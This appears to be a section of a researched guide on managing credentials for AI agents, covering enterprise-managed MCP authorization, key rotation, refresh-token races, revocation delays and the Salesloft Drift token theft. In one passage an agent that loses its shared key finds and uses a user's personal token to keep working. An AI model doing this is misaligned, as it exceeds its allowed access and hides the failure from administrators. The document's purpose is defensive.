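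Support is narrowest among identity providers. The extension's documentation mentions Microsoft's Azure AD (now called Entra) as an example, but Anthropic did not support it at launch. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026) describes work on Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, but the Keycloak project advises against using the feature in production. Auth0, Okta's sign-in service for developers, limits its beta to applications that can keep a secret, which excludes those that run entirely on a user's device.

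Okta (2026) published a longer list in June, with more than 25 early adopters, including Cursor, Docker and Cloudflare. It warned in the announcement that some features might arrive late or not at all. Okta planned to offer the supported applications to its customers from August. According to an undated Okta support page, however, administrators need to open a support case to get early access, so a company should check what its account includes before planning around EMA.

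None of these lists includes GitHub or a specialist payment service. If 5 of the example company's 12 services support EMA, EMA cuts the number of approvals from 480 to 280. When Alice leaves, someone would still have to check the other seven services, including the code host and the payment system, where a forgotten token could do the most damage.

A gateway can help with agent applications that lack support. Posta, Pathan and Kobler's *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth* describes an open-source gateway that sits between the agent and the MCP server and carries out both exchanges for the application. The gateway needs its own credentials for the identity provider and for the service, so the company has to protect it like any other broker. The gateway cannot help with a service that does not accept the assertions.

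ID-JAG, the standard EMA is built on, is still a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Revision 04, dated May 21, 2026, was set to expire on November 22, the usual six months later. Existing products still work after a draft expires, but the draft's field names and rules may still change. For example, it does not settle what an application should do when the identity provider requires Alice to sign in again with a stronger method. WorkOS expects services to maintain both EMA and ordinary OAuth for some time.

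Services also have to change how they register applications. Many MCP servers let an unknown application register itself on first contact and receive a new identifier. This doesn't work with EMA, because the identity provider's assertion must contain an identifier that the service already recognises. According to Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, MCP now discourages self-registration in general, in favour of identifiers that are web addresses where the service can read a description of the application. The identity provider and the service can then use the same identifier without anyone keeping a list of matching names.

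### Identity services from cloud providers

EMA starts with a person signing in. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer services that give an agent its own identity, and the designs they introduced in 2025 differ in how the agent gets a usable token.

Amazon's AgentCore Identity combines an agent's identity with a token vault. The agent's code shows which agent it is and which user it is working for, and receives a token for the outside service. This suits services that don't support Amazon's identities, but the agent's code can read the token.

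Microsoft's Entra Agent ID puts agents in the same directory as staff, where administrators can apply similar access policies to both. The agents have no passwords or keys of their own. A shared template, called a blueprint, holds the credential and obtains tokens for every agent created from it. This means administrators have fewer secrets to manage, but anyone who stole a blueprint's credential could act as any of its agents.

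Google gives agents that run on its cloud an identity that follows SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity. Google ties each agent's access tokens to that agent's own certificate, so a copied token should not work elsewhere. This is the strongest protection of the three against token theft, but it relies on Google controlling both the machine where the agent runs and the service that checks the certificate.

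South warned in 2025 that with separate systems of this kind, developers would have to build the same integration repeatedly and each system would have its own weaknesses. If the example company ran agents on two clouds, it would have to administer two kinds of agent identity, and its chat service might not support either.

### Where central sign-on does not help

EMA works only with services that can issue access tokens. If one of the company's 12 services accepts only API keys, the identity provider's assertion doesn't work there, and the company still has to keep the key in a vault or behind a broker. EMA also can't control access to an MCP server that has no login, because the server doesn't require a token.

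Engineers can also bypass central sign-on. Anthropic lets administrators require that connectors, its term for links between Claude and outside services, use only the identity provider. This stops Alice from linking a personal account in Claude, but it does not cover a personal access token that she creates on a service's settings page and gives to a command-line tool. Her company would have to restrict such tokens at each service, if the service allows it.

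**Scheduled agents** are a poor fit for EMA because it grants access on behalf of a person who has signed in. Suppose an agent summarises bug reports at 3 a.m. The application could use a refresh token from Alice's last sign-in to request new assertions, if the identity provider allows this. The job would then fail when the token expired or Alice left the company, and perhaps nobody would notice for days.

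The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a separate extension, OAuth Client Credentials, for programs that work without a user. The program signs in as itself, so the nightly job can keep running after Alice leaves the company. But the service can no longer limit the job to what Alice may see, so an administrator has to choose the job's permissions, and someone has to look after its credential. This is usually the better choice for a job that serves a whole team. A job that reads Alice's own mail should instead be limited to what she may see, and should stop when she leaves. Neither extension is on by default, and the agent application has to support whichever one the company chooses.

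Central sign-on also records less than some of its promoters suggest. Okta advertises a central audit trail of agents' actions, but according to WorkOS, the extension's specification says that the identity provider does not receive the traffic between the application and the MCP server. The identity provider can record that Alice's application obtained access to the chat service at 10:00, but not which messages the agent read afterwards. To find that out, the company needs logs from the application, the MCP server or a gateway between them.

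Central sign-on also does not stop prompt injection. The identity provider approves the connection before the agent reads any planted text, and it does not examine each message.

**Dependence on one identity provider** affects reliability and security. Suppose access tokens last an hour, assertions last five minutes and the identity provider fails at 9:00. Agents keep working with the tokens they have, but nearly all lose access to every connected service by shortly after 10:00. Longer-lived tokens would keep agents working through a longer outage, but a stolen token would also work for longer.

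An intruder who controlled the identity provider could obtain assertions for any of the 40 engineers. Much of this danger exists without EMA, because the same services rely on the identity provider for ordinary sign-in and the intruder could already log in as Alice. EMA makes the attack quicker to automate, since software can obtain tokens for one service after another without a browser. Once agents depend on the policies that set which applications may reach which services, it therefore matters more that administrators must use strong sign-in and that any change to those policies triggers an alert.

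## Rotation and short-lived credentials

Central sign-on gives agents tokens that expire automatically, but only at services that support it. The example company's code host and payment system do not, so its agents still use fixed keys there. To limit how long such a key works, the company has to replace it regularly. AWS recommends doing so at least every 90 days.

### Replacing a key without stopping the agents

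Rotating a key safely requires having two working keys for a while. AWS allows this, and *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less*, a check for AWS accounts from the security firm Tenable, lists the commands.

1. An administrator creates a second key and leaves the first one active.
2. The administrator puts the second key everywhere that agents read the first, such as a broker or the settings on each laptop.
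3. The administrator checks when anything last used the first key. A recent use means that some agent still has it.
4. Once the first key seems unused, the administrator sets it to inactive.
5. If an agent then fails, the administrator reactivates the first key, updates that agent and checks again.
6. After a waiting period without failures, the administrator deletes the first key.

Tenable advises against deleting the old key immediately, even when the records show no use of it. An administrator can reactivate an inactive key but cannot restore a deleted one. The waiting period before deletion has to be longer than the longest gap between uses. For example, an agent that prepares invoices on the first of each month could have no need for the key during a two-week wait, then fail after the deletion.

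Some services allow only one key at a time, so agents lose access from when the old key stops working until they receive the new one. A broker shortens this gap because the administrator changes the key in one place.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, caused an outage by deleting credentials that were still in use. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how engineers created new credentials for the program through which customers reach R2, the company's storage service. They left an option out of the installation commands, so the new credentials went to a development copy of the program. Eighteen minutes later they deleted the old ones, which the live program was still using.

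The deletion took time to spread through the storage system, and failures began only an hour later. For the next 67 minutes, all writes and about 35% of reads failed. The engineers first suspected that the new credentials had not spread properly. They created another set and installed it with the same option missing, so it went to the wrong program again.

A company could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent's key, although no agent was involved in this case. Cloudflare had used the service's general health to judge whether the change had worked. It now logs the last characters of the credential's non-secret identifier, and engineers must see the new identifier in the storage system's logs before deleting the old credential.

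### When nobody knows which agents use a key

If all 40 engineers share one payment key, its last-used time may show that it was used at 3 a.m., but not which laptop or agent used it. AWS suggests checking its activity logs to find out where and how a key is used, but those logs help less when 40 laptops connect through the same office network. OpenAI's *Access tokens* warns that ownership becomes similarly unclear when unrelated teams reuse one person's token.

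If the company leaves the old key active, every forgotten copy keeps working. It can instead deactivate the key and see what fails, but an agent that can no longer use its key may find another way to finish its task, as the coding assistant with the missing configuration file did. Suppose Alice's agent can no longer use the shared GitHub key, so it finds and uses her personal token. The agent now has all of Alice's permissions, but its work continues, so the administrator sees no failure and deletes the old key.

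Giving each agent its own key avoids most of this, because the last-used time then refers to one agent. If many agents already share a key, the company can deactivate it during working hours while someone watches for failed requests and unexpected use of other credentials.

### What running sessions do with a replaced key

An agent session may continue for hours after a key changes. Anthropic and OpenAI handle such sessions differently when the key is in one of their vaults.

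Anthropic re-reads stored credentials periodically, so a replacement reaches running sessions without a restart. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, which announced the feature in June 2026, said that sessions would use a new value on their next call. The November documentation describes only periodic checks and gives no interval, so an administrator should keep the old key active until its last-used time stops changing.

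As of the end of October 2026, an existing sandbox on OpenAI's platform keeps the environment credential it started with, and only a new session receives the replacement. If a six-hour session starts at 9:55 and the company changes the key at 10:00, the company must either keep the old key working until 15:55 or stop the session and start another. OpenAI states this rule for environment credentials, not for the credentials it uses to connect to MCP servers.

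Anthropic's method is more convenient, but it spreads mistakes faster. Anthropic does not test a credential when someone stores it, so a mistyped key could break running sessions. On OpenAI's platform the same mistake would affect only sandboxes created after the change. In both cases the company can recover quickly if the old key is still active.

### How much a shorter lifetime helps

Suppose a credential works for a time *T* and leaks at a random moment *t* during that time. If nobody notices, the thief can use it for the remaining *T* − *t*. When every moment is equally likely, the average is

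(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (*T* − *t*) d*t* = *T*/2.

A 90-day key therefore gives a thief 45 days on average, and a one-hour token gives 30 minutes. These figures assume that the thief cannot renew the credential and that leaks are spread evenly over its life. The second assumption is often too optimistic, because people tend to paste a key into a configuration file when the key is new, and a key that leaks on its first day is exposed for nearly the whole of *T*.

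If the company notices each leak after a time *D*, shorter than *T*, and cancels the key at once, the average exposure becomes *D* − *D*²/(2*T*). With a 90-day key and a 30-day delay, rotation cuts the average exposure from 30 days to 25. With a one-day delay, it saves only about eight minutes. Replacing keys every 90 days therefore mainly protects against leaks that nobody notices.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that, of 10,616 AWS keys that had surfaced publicly since August 2022, 88% still worked in August 2026. The median age of the 2,903 working keys whose age the firm could read was five years. AWS had marked 929 of the working keys as exposed and restricted them, but their owners had not removed them. An expiry date would have disabled these keys without anyone having to act.

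Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding and analysing leaked keys, reports that 86% of the 2,903 working keys in its sample had no newer key alongside them. This does not show how often companies rotate keys, because an owner who had completed a rotation would have deleted the old key, leaving it out of the sample. Many of the keys also belonged to abandoned projects, since the median account that the firm could check had spent three cents in a month. Still, 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's AWS account.

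Shorter lifetimes help much less when a thief uses a stolen credential quickly. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a test in which someone tried AWS keys within minutes of the keys appearing on GitHub, although almost all the attempts came from a single company. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, recounts an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November. An attacker's agent searched GitHub, found a leaked secret, signed in with it and began taking data from a cloud vault, all within five minutes of starting.

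Under the same assumptions, if the thief first tries a stolen credential after a delay *d* shorter than *T*, the chance that it still works is 1 − *d*/*T*.

| Delay between leak and first use | One-hour token still works | 90-day key still works |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | More than 99% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | More than 99% |
| 1 day | 0% | 99% |
| 60 days | 0% | 33% |

A one-hour token is almost useless to someone who finds it in an old commit or a saved settings file. The short lifetime offers little protection against a program that watches for new leaks, so the token still needs a narrow scope.

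### Why a stolen refresh token undoes the benefit

A thief who copies Alice's refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until the refresh token expires. GitHub's refresh tokens last six months, which would make the average exposure three months instead of 30 minutes. If each exchange also returns a new refresh token with a full lifetime, the thief can continue indefinitely.

The IETF's security guidance for OAuth requires an application that can keep a secret, such as one on a company server, to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token. A thief would then need the application's own credential as well as the token. An application on Alice's laptop usually cannot keep such a secret. For these applications, the authorization server must do one of two things.

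A refresh token can be tied to a cryptographic key, which the application must prove it has each time it uses the token. This fails if malware copies both the token and the key, as it could if they were stored in ordinary files. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents it from being copied, though malware on the computer could still use the key while the machine is on.

In refresh token rotation, the server issues a new refresh token at every exchange and retires the previous one. If an agent and a thief both have the same token, whichever uses it second presents a retired token. The server can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the active token and the user has to authorise the agent again. The thief may have had access for some time by then. If the user has stopped using the agent, it never presents the retired token, and the thief can keep renewing access undetected.

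### Parallel agents that cancel each other's tokens

Refresh token rotation can also cause legitimate use by Alice's own agents to be treated as token theft. Aident's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?* explains how this happens when two processes share a login.

1. Both processes read the same refresh token, R1.
2. The first process exchanges R1 and receives R2.
3. The second process sends R1, which the server has just retired.
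4. The server rejects R1 and may revoke R2 too, as a precaution against theft.
5. Every session that relied on this login stops working until Alice signs in again.

Sessions that share an access token all find that it has expired at about the same time, which makes such collisions more likely. Aident cites a report of this pattern in Claude Code, where processes that had started within seconds of each other all needed authorization again. According to MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, an earlier release had fixed a related fault that lost refresh tokens when several servers refreshed at once.

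A user of the code editor Cursor describes similar symptoms in *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*. The user reports that with about four windows open, at least one MCP login failed within a day. This single report cannot establish that competing refreshes were the cause.

OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* explains how to avoid token conflicts when running OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on build servers. Codex keeps its tokens in a file called `auth.json` and refreshes them when they are about eight days old or when a service rejects them. Each server, or each series of jobs that run one after another, needs its own copy of the file, and jobs that run at the same time must not share one. A job must also save the refreshed file for the next run, since restoring the original would bring back a retired token. For automated jobs, OpenAI recommends an API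 key as the first choice, which avoids these conflicts but leaves the organisation using Codex with a fixed key to rotate.

Some servers accept a retired refresh token for a short grace period. In *OAuth rotating tokens*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, a developer describes a ten-minute grace period but still gets errors from requests that all finish within two seconds. The grace period also lets a thief use a retired token for those ten minutes without triggering reuse detection.

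Programmers often use a lock so that one process refreshes the token while the others wait. If the lock expires before that process gets a reply, another can start the same refresh. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) recommends a conditional write instead. The process saves its new token only if the store still contains the token it started with, so a slow process cannot overwrite a newer token with an older one.

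For a company with many agents, the simplest arrangement is to have one service refresh all the tokens and give agents only access tokens, or no tokens at all. A vault can do this, as long as no other copy of the refresh token is in use. If Alice stores her chat login in a vault but leaves the same refresh token on her laptop, a refresh by either one can invalidate the other's copy.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

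If an agent will use a one-hour token for a three-hour job, a way to renew the token must be in place before the job starts. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can refresh OAuth tokens for MCP servers if the company stores a refresh token in the vault. For Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a company can write a helper script that supplies tokens. Cowork runs the script again when a credential expires during a session, and marks the request so that the script can avoid opening a login page when the user may be away.

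Refreshing can fail too, for instance because Alice has withdrawn her approval. Anthropic notifies the company when it cannot refresh a token, and offers a test with three results. "Valid" means the token works, and "invalid" means Alice has to authorise the connection again. "Unknown" means there is a temporary fault, such as a network failure, so the company should wait and retry before asking Alice to sign in again.

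An agent may need a user's approval while the user is asleep. Auth0's *Secure Your AI* describes an agent that discovers at 2 a.m. that it has lost access to a service, or needs permission for something risky such as a transfer of funds. Auth0's product sends a request to the user's phone, and the agent waits for the answer. The job may wait until morning, but the alternative is to give the agent a credential that lasts all night and permits the transfer without the user's approval.

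An expired token can also leave work half done. If an agent has issued 25 of 40 refunds when its token expires, a new session that starts from the beginning could pay 25 customers twice. The refund tool should record each refund and reject duplicates. Refreshing the token a few minutes before it expires makes such interruptions rarer, but it can't prevent them when an approval is withdrawn.

### Credentials created on demand

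A refresh token is itself a stored secret. HashiCorp's Vault can instead create a separate login for a task and remove it when it expires. HashiCorp calls such logins dynamic secrets. *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets* (Lynch and Panchal) describes a design for an agent that answers questions from a company database.

1. Alice signs in through the identity provider, and the agent receives a signed token that lists her groups.
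2. The agent exchanges this for a token that identifies both Alice and the agent, and sends it to an MCP server.
3. The MCP server presents the token to Vault. Vault checks that it came from the expected agent and was meant for this server.
4. Vault matches Alice's groups to a set of permissions and gives the MCP server a short-lived Vault token.
5. The MCP server uses that token to request a database login. Vault creates a new user name and password in the database, with permissions that match Alice's role.
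6. The MCP server runs the query and returns the result to the agent. Vault removes the login when its time limit ends.

The model never receives the database password, and a copy that leaked into a log would soon stop working. Each login also belongs to one request, so an administrator can cancel that login without affecting other agents.

When Vault creates logins this way, agents cannot obtain new ones if it fails. Lynch and Panchal also warn that the database will have to handle more connections. They describe an alternative in which Vault changes the password of an existing account on a schedule. This puts less load on the database, but several sessions may share the account, which makes it harder to tell who ran each query.

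The design still relies on some fixed secrets. In the published example, the agent proves its identity to Microsoft's identity provider with a stored client secret, which someone still has to rotate. Vault also needs a database account that can create others. The token's scope is also broader than the task needs, since the agent requests permission to read products but the token shown in reply also permits writing and deleting them.

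Dynamic secrets work only where Vault can create and remove accounts automatically. Databases and large cloud services usually allow this. If a payment system issues keys only through a settings page, Vault can store and distribute the key, but somebody still has to replace it manually.

### Programs that prove where they run

Workload identity can replace the agent's stored client secret when the platform running the agent can attest to its identity. Suppose the company's nightly bug-summary agent runs on a hosting platform and needs files from AWS.

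1. The platform gives the agent a signed statement that identifies the company, the project and the program, with an expiry time.
2. The agent sends this statement to AWS.
3. AWS checks the signature with the platform's public key and compares the statement with a rule set by the company. The rule might accept only the live version of the bug-summary program.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials with the permissions that the rule allows.

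Digital Applied's *Secrets Management & Key Rotation* (2026) gives the example of Vercel, a web hosting platform whose signed tokens last 60 minutes. A thief who copies one can use it for 30 minutes on average, which is half its lifetime (*T*/2). There is no refresh token to steal, because getting another token requires running on the platform as the program it was issued to. The *T*/2 calculation works best in this situation.

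AWS warns against using accounts with fixed keys for software that handles real data, and recommends signing in through an identity provider instead. A company that can do without fixed AWS keys therefore has little reason to keep them and rotate them every 90 days.

Like central sign-on, workload identity does not stop prompt injection. The company's rule also has to be specific, because a rule that accepts any program on a shared platform would also accept an attacker's. The method suits servers better than the 40 laptops, which usually have no platform that can verify what is running.

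### Whether scheduled rotation is worth the trouble

If each of the 40 engineers has a personal key for each of 12 services, replacing every key every 90 days means about 1,950 replacements a year. At ten minutes each, that takes about 325 hours. With a broker that holds 12 keys, the company makes 49 replacements a year, which take about eight hours.

Replacing credentials by hand more often also creates more chances of an outage like Cloudflare's. If one manual replacement in 200 caused an outage, replacing the broker's 12 keys every 90 days would cause about one outage every four years, while replacing them weekly would cause about three a year. That error rate is invented, but a company that shortens its schedule without automating the work could easily do more harm than good.

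Clutch Security (2024), which sells protection for software credentials, argues that rotation gives a false sense of security. Its researchers deliberately leaked credentials on public sites, and attackers used some within seconds. Attackers compromised credentials at the same rate when the researchers replaced them hourly and leaked the replacements. Because the experiment gave attackers each new credential, it shows that rotation achieves little while a leak stays open, as it would if a skill printed its key every time an agent ran it. The experiment did not test whether rotation helps after a single leak.

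Clutch also cites advice from NIST, the US standards agency, against changing passwords periodically without evidence of compromise. That advice concerns passwords that people memorise. People who must change them regularly often choose weaker ones or make small, predictable changes. This problem doesn't arise with API keys, because services generate them at random and a new key is as strong as the old one.

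Cloudflare kept rotating credentials after its outage but changed its process. It required engineers to use release software that selects the correct environment, and added to its written procedures a previously unwritten rule that two people check each change. It also began work on automatic tests of new keys. After a later breach through Drift, an outside tool connected to its customer records, Cloudflare replaced the secrets of all its connected services and started rotating them weekly. Weekly rotation reduces the average unnoticed exposure to three and a half days.

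Automation can do most of the work of rotation and prevent some of the outages, but it cannot fix a leak or narrow a key's permissions. The example company would gain most by replacing fixed keys with workload identity or dynamic secrets where services allow it, then moving the remaining keys into a broker that rotates them automatically. Where a service offers only manual replacement, an annual change may be enough for a key that reads bug reports, while the payment key justifies the work of a 90-day schedule.

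Each planned replacement of a key shows which agents depend on it, while the old key can still be switched back on. If the company later has to cancel the key in an emergency, it will already know which agents will stop.

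## Revoking an agent's access

When Alice leaves the company, an administrator can disable her work account within a minute. But her agents may keep working, because services have already issued them tokens and some of their keys do not depend on her account. Alice may also have copied a key to her own computer.

### What the company has to cancel

Different systems hold the parts of an agent's access, so cancelling one part usually leaves the others in place.

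| What to cancel | Where | What may happen if the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's sign-in | Identity provider | Her agents obtain new tokens |
| The grant, meaning her approval of an application | Each outside service | The application obtains new tokens |
| Refresh token | The authorization server that issued it | Whoever holds it keeps renewing access |
| Access tokens already issued | The same server | Each one works until it expires |
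| Vault entry | The vault | A colleague or program starts a new session with it |
| Running session | The platform or laptop that runs the agent | The agent continues its task |
| Access passed to other agents | Wherever those agents run | They continue their part of the task |
| Copied keys | The service that issued the key | Every copy still works, including those in forks |

According to OpenAI's documentation on vaults, deleting a stored credential does not revoke the original token with the service that issued it or stop a running session. The organisation's own application has to do both. If an administrator deletes Alice's chat credential from the vault at 10:00 and does nothing else, an agent she started at 9:55 may still be posting messages at 10:30.

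On Anthropic's platform, deleting a credential takes effect in running sessions at the next periodic check. A company can also archive a vault, which erases the secrets but keeps a record of the credentials for auditing. When someone leaves, archiving is better than deleting, which leaves no record of the credential in the vault. Anthropic notes that new sessions cannot use an archived vault, while running sessions continue. Running sessions should lose their credentials at the next check, but the agent can still work with any files it has already read. The company should therefore also stop the session, and cancel the token at the chat service in case another copy exists.

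South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which removes its identity and all the rights attached to it. If a company cancels all of an agent's credentials but doesn't de-provision it, the agent may keep its account and stay registered and trusted, and someone could later give it a new credential.

Companies already automate this for staff accounts with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts when personnel records change. An experimental extension would give each agent a similar record with a named owner. Alice's company could then list the agents she owned, delete her personal ones and transfer the nightly bug-summary agent to a colleague.

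### How a cancellation takes effect

OAuth has a standard method for cancelling a token, which the IETF published in 2013 as RFC 7009.

1. The application that holds the token sends it to the authorization server's revocation address and identifies itself.
2. The authorization server checks that it issued the token to this application.
3. The server invalidates the token. If it is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate access tokens from the same grant. The standard requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens.

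*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) notes that OAuth revocation takes place at the server that issued the token, so Alice's 12 services could require 12 separate requests. The method is also awkward for administrators because the application has to send the request and include the token, which a write-only vault never returns. The company's application may have kept a copy of the original refresh token, but the vault may have since exchanged that token for a newer one. Withdrawing the grant on the service's own settings page is often easier because it does not require the token.

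Cancelling an access token has an effect only if the server that receives the token detects the cancellation. Some servers check each token with its issuer on every request. A cancelled token then fails on the next request, but every request takes a little longer, and agents lose access if the issuer is down. A server can reduce both problems by reusing each result for, say, five minutes, but a cancelled token may then work for up to five more minutes.

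Other servers accept a signed token without contacting the issuer. They verify the signature with the issuer's public key and read the expiry time from the token. This is fast and works when the issuer is unreachable, but these servers will keep accepting a token that the issuer has cancelled until it expires.

Systems can close this gap by notifying each other of security events. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a protocol for doing this in nearly real time. When an administrator disables Alice's account, the identity provider could notify each connected service, which could then reject her tokens even though their signatures are still valid. South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let an identity provider directly instruct a service to end a user's sessions. Both work only if the service has built support for receiving these messages and acts on them.

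South nevertheless calls revocation "largely unsolved" for agents that pass access to other agents. Some token formats let an agent create a narrower token for a helper without contacting the issuer. If Alice cancels the first agent's access, she may have no clear way to cancel the tokens further down the chain. South suggests limiting the number of operations each token allows. At 20 calls a minute, an agent with an hour-long token could make 1,200 calls, whereas a token limited to 50 calls would run out in two and a half minutes. This makes the number of calls predictable, but not the harm each call does.

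### Why Alice's agent can work until 10:58

The time between a reason to cancel access and the moment it stops is the sum of four parts:

delay = detection + decision + propagation + remaining token life

The delay in revoking an agent's access has four parts. Detection is the time it takes to notice a reason to revoke access, and decision is the time it takes to choose what to cancel. Propagation is the time the change needs to reach the systems that issue tokens. The last part is the remaining life of tokens those systems issued before the change reached them.

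The company knows the date of Alice's departure, so detection and decision take no time, and the identity provider can apply the change at once. But her agent application obtained a one-hour token for the chat service at 9:58. If the chat service's MCP server checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the token works until 10:58, nearly an hour after Alice has left.

If 12 services each issued a one-hour token at a random moment in the previous hour, the tokens have an average of 30 minutes left. But the company has to wait for the last one to expire, which takes about 55 minutes on average (60 × 12/13).

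Central sign-on does not remove this delay by itself. Tabata and Obuchi list an employee's departure among the events that Enterprise-Managed Authorization can handle centrally, but the chat service's authorization server still issues the access tokens. From 10:00 the identity provider can refuse to issue new assertions to Alice's application, but it cannot cancel the 9:58 token on its own.

Alice's application can even use an assertion to get a new token after she has left. Suppose the identity provider issued an assertion at 9:59 that was valid for five minutes. If the application exchanges it at 10:03 and the chat service does not check whether her account is still active, the resulting token works until 11:03. The longest possible delay is the assertion's lifetime plus the access token's, here 65 minutes.

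| How the chat service's server checks tokens | What else has to happen | When the 9:58 token stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry time only | Nothing | 10:58 |
| With the issuer, reusing answers for five minutes | The issuer cancels the token at 10:00 | By 10:05 |
| With the issuer, at every request | The issuer cancels the token at 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Signature, plus a list of cancelled users | The identity provider sends a security event and the service acts on it | Shortly after 10:00 |

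Central sign-on therefore blocks new sign-ins instantly, but it revokes existing tokens that quickly only in the last three rows, and in two of those there is a slight delay. A company can test this by disabling a trial account while its agent is working and timing how long the agent's requests continue to succeed.

Fifty-eight minutes is still short compared with the life of an API key. If 5 of the company's 12 services support central sign-on, an administrator has to cancel the agent's access to the other 7 by hand. At ten minutes each, the administrator finishes at 11:10, after the chat token has expired. The administrator should therefore start with the payment system and leave the least sensitive service until last.

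Some of this work has shortcuts. A classic GitHub token can reach only what its owner can, so removing Alice from the company's GitHub organisation stops her tokens, including those administrators cannot see, from reaching its private repositories. The company doesn't have to replace its payment key if it keeps the key in a broker and Alice never saw it. If everyone knows Alice is leaving, the company can also stop issuing tokens to her agents at 8:55. Even a token obtained with an assertion issued just before then would expire by 10:00.

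### Requests already under way

A cancellation cannot undo what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of a cancellation depends on how far the operation has progressed. Revoking access to a data source blocks future reads, but the agent keeps what it has stored. Once the agent has submitted a request, only the service carrying out the request can stop it. Nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient.

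Revocation is hardest when the result of a request is unknown. Suppose Alice's agent sends the payment system a request for a $40 refund to a customer, and the connection fails before a response arrives. Cancelling the agent's token prevents it from trying again, but the customer may already have received the money. The company has to check the payment system and should count the $40 as spent until it knows. Otherwise another agent might issue the refund again.

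Services often recognise a repeated request because it carries the same identifier as the original. This works well for an ordinary program, which retries exactly the same operation. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a failure by making a new plan, such as splitting the request in two, which the service doesn't recognise as a repeat. The company's refund tool should therefore attach the identifier to the order, so that two refunds of $20 count against the same $40.

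It also helps to stop Alice's running sessions before cancelling their tokens, so that no agent looks for another credential mid-task.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat product, to take data from a large number of companies. Companies put Drift on their websites so that visitors could contact them. Many had also connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the OAuth tokens for these connections. With the tokens, the attacker could enter the companies' Salesforce accounts without breaking into Salesforce itself.

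The intrusion began months earlier. According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June, downloaded code and added a guest user. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's security firm, found that the attacker used GitHub personal access tokens to search for more secrets. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens.

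These accounts describe a break-in at a vendor, with no sign that anyone tricked the chat agent. Any vendor that stores its customers' tokens could suffer the same theft. Agent vendors are especially exposed because an agent is of little use until customers connect it to other services.

According to Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thefts from Salesforce ran from August 8 to at least August 18. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though fewer may have lost data. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* mentions only "a small number of customers".

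The most detailed timeline from a victim comes from Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift on its website. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 on August 12. Over the next few days the attacker counted the records, studied how the support team handled cases and looked up how many requests Salesforce allowed. The export, on August 17, took just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the export job to hide the export, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

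On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce. Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until August 23. Workday, which sells personnel software, also learned of the problem that day, then disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens.

Salesloft announced that it had revoked the connections on August 20, the day it detected the problem. The first known thefts had happened twelve days earlier, so almost all of the delay was in detection. Cloudflare's data was stolen three days before the revocation, and the attacker never returned. Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens.

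Checking where requests came from might have helped more. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known set of IP addresses, and Salesloft later advised its partners to treat a successful login from any other address as suspect. If Salesforce customers had blocked logins from other addresses beforehand, the stolen tokens would probably not have worked from the attacker's servers.

The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially believed the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

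The steps left to customers depended on how they had connected Drift. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth connections itself by replacing the client keys it managed centrally, and customers then only had to sign in again. It could not do this for connections that used API keys, so customers had to find each one in Drift's settings, revoke its key at the service that had issued it and create a new key.

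Affected customers also had to search their own Salesforce data for secrets. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens, which its customers had pasted into support cases. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them. So one stolen Drift token exposed credentials belonging to people who may never have heard of Drift. Secrets in such places are common. GitGuardian reports that about 28% of incidents begin entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

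Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16, with some connections still to restore.

### Old keys and fast attackers

Many owners never cancel a leaked key. In January 2025, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and nearly 70% still worked. When it repeated the test in January 2026, the figure was still above 64%. Only about one in twelve of the secrets that worked in 2025 had stopped working a year later. At that rate, it would take nearly eight more years for half of the rest to stop working.

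The test does not show what these secrets give access to. Many may belong to abandoned projects, like many of the AWS keys that Truffle Security examined. But the result is consistent with what happened to LiteLLM's master key, which its developers removed from view but did not revoke. Removing a key from a file feels like a fix and doesn't break anything, while revoking it may stop forgotten agents that still use it, particularly if the company has never carried out a planned key replacement.

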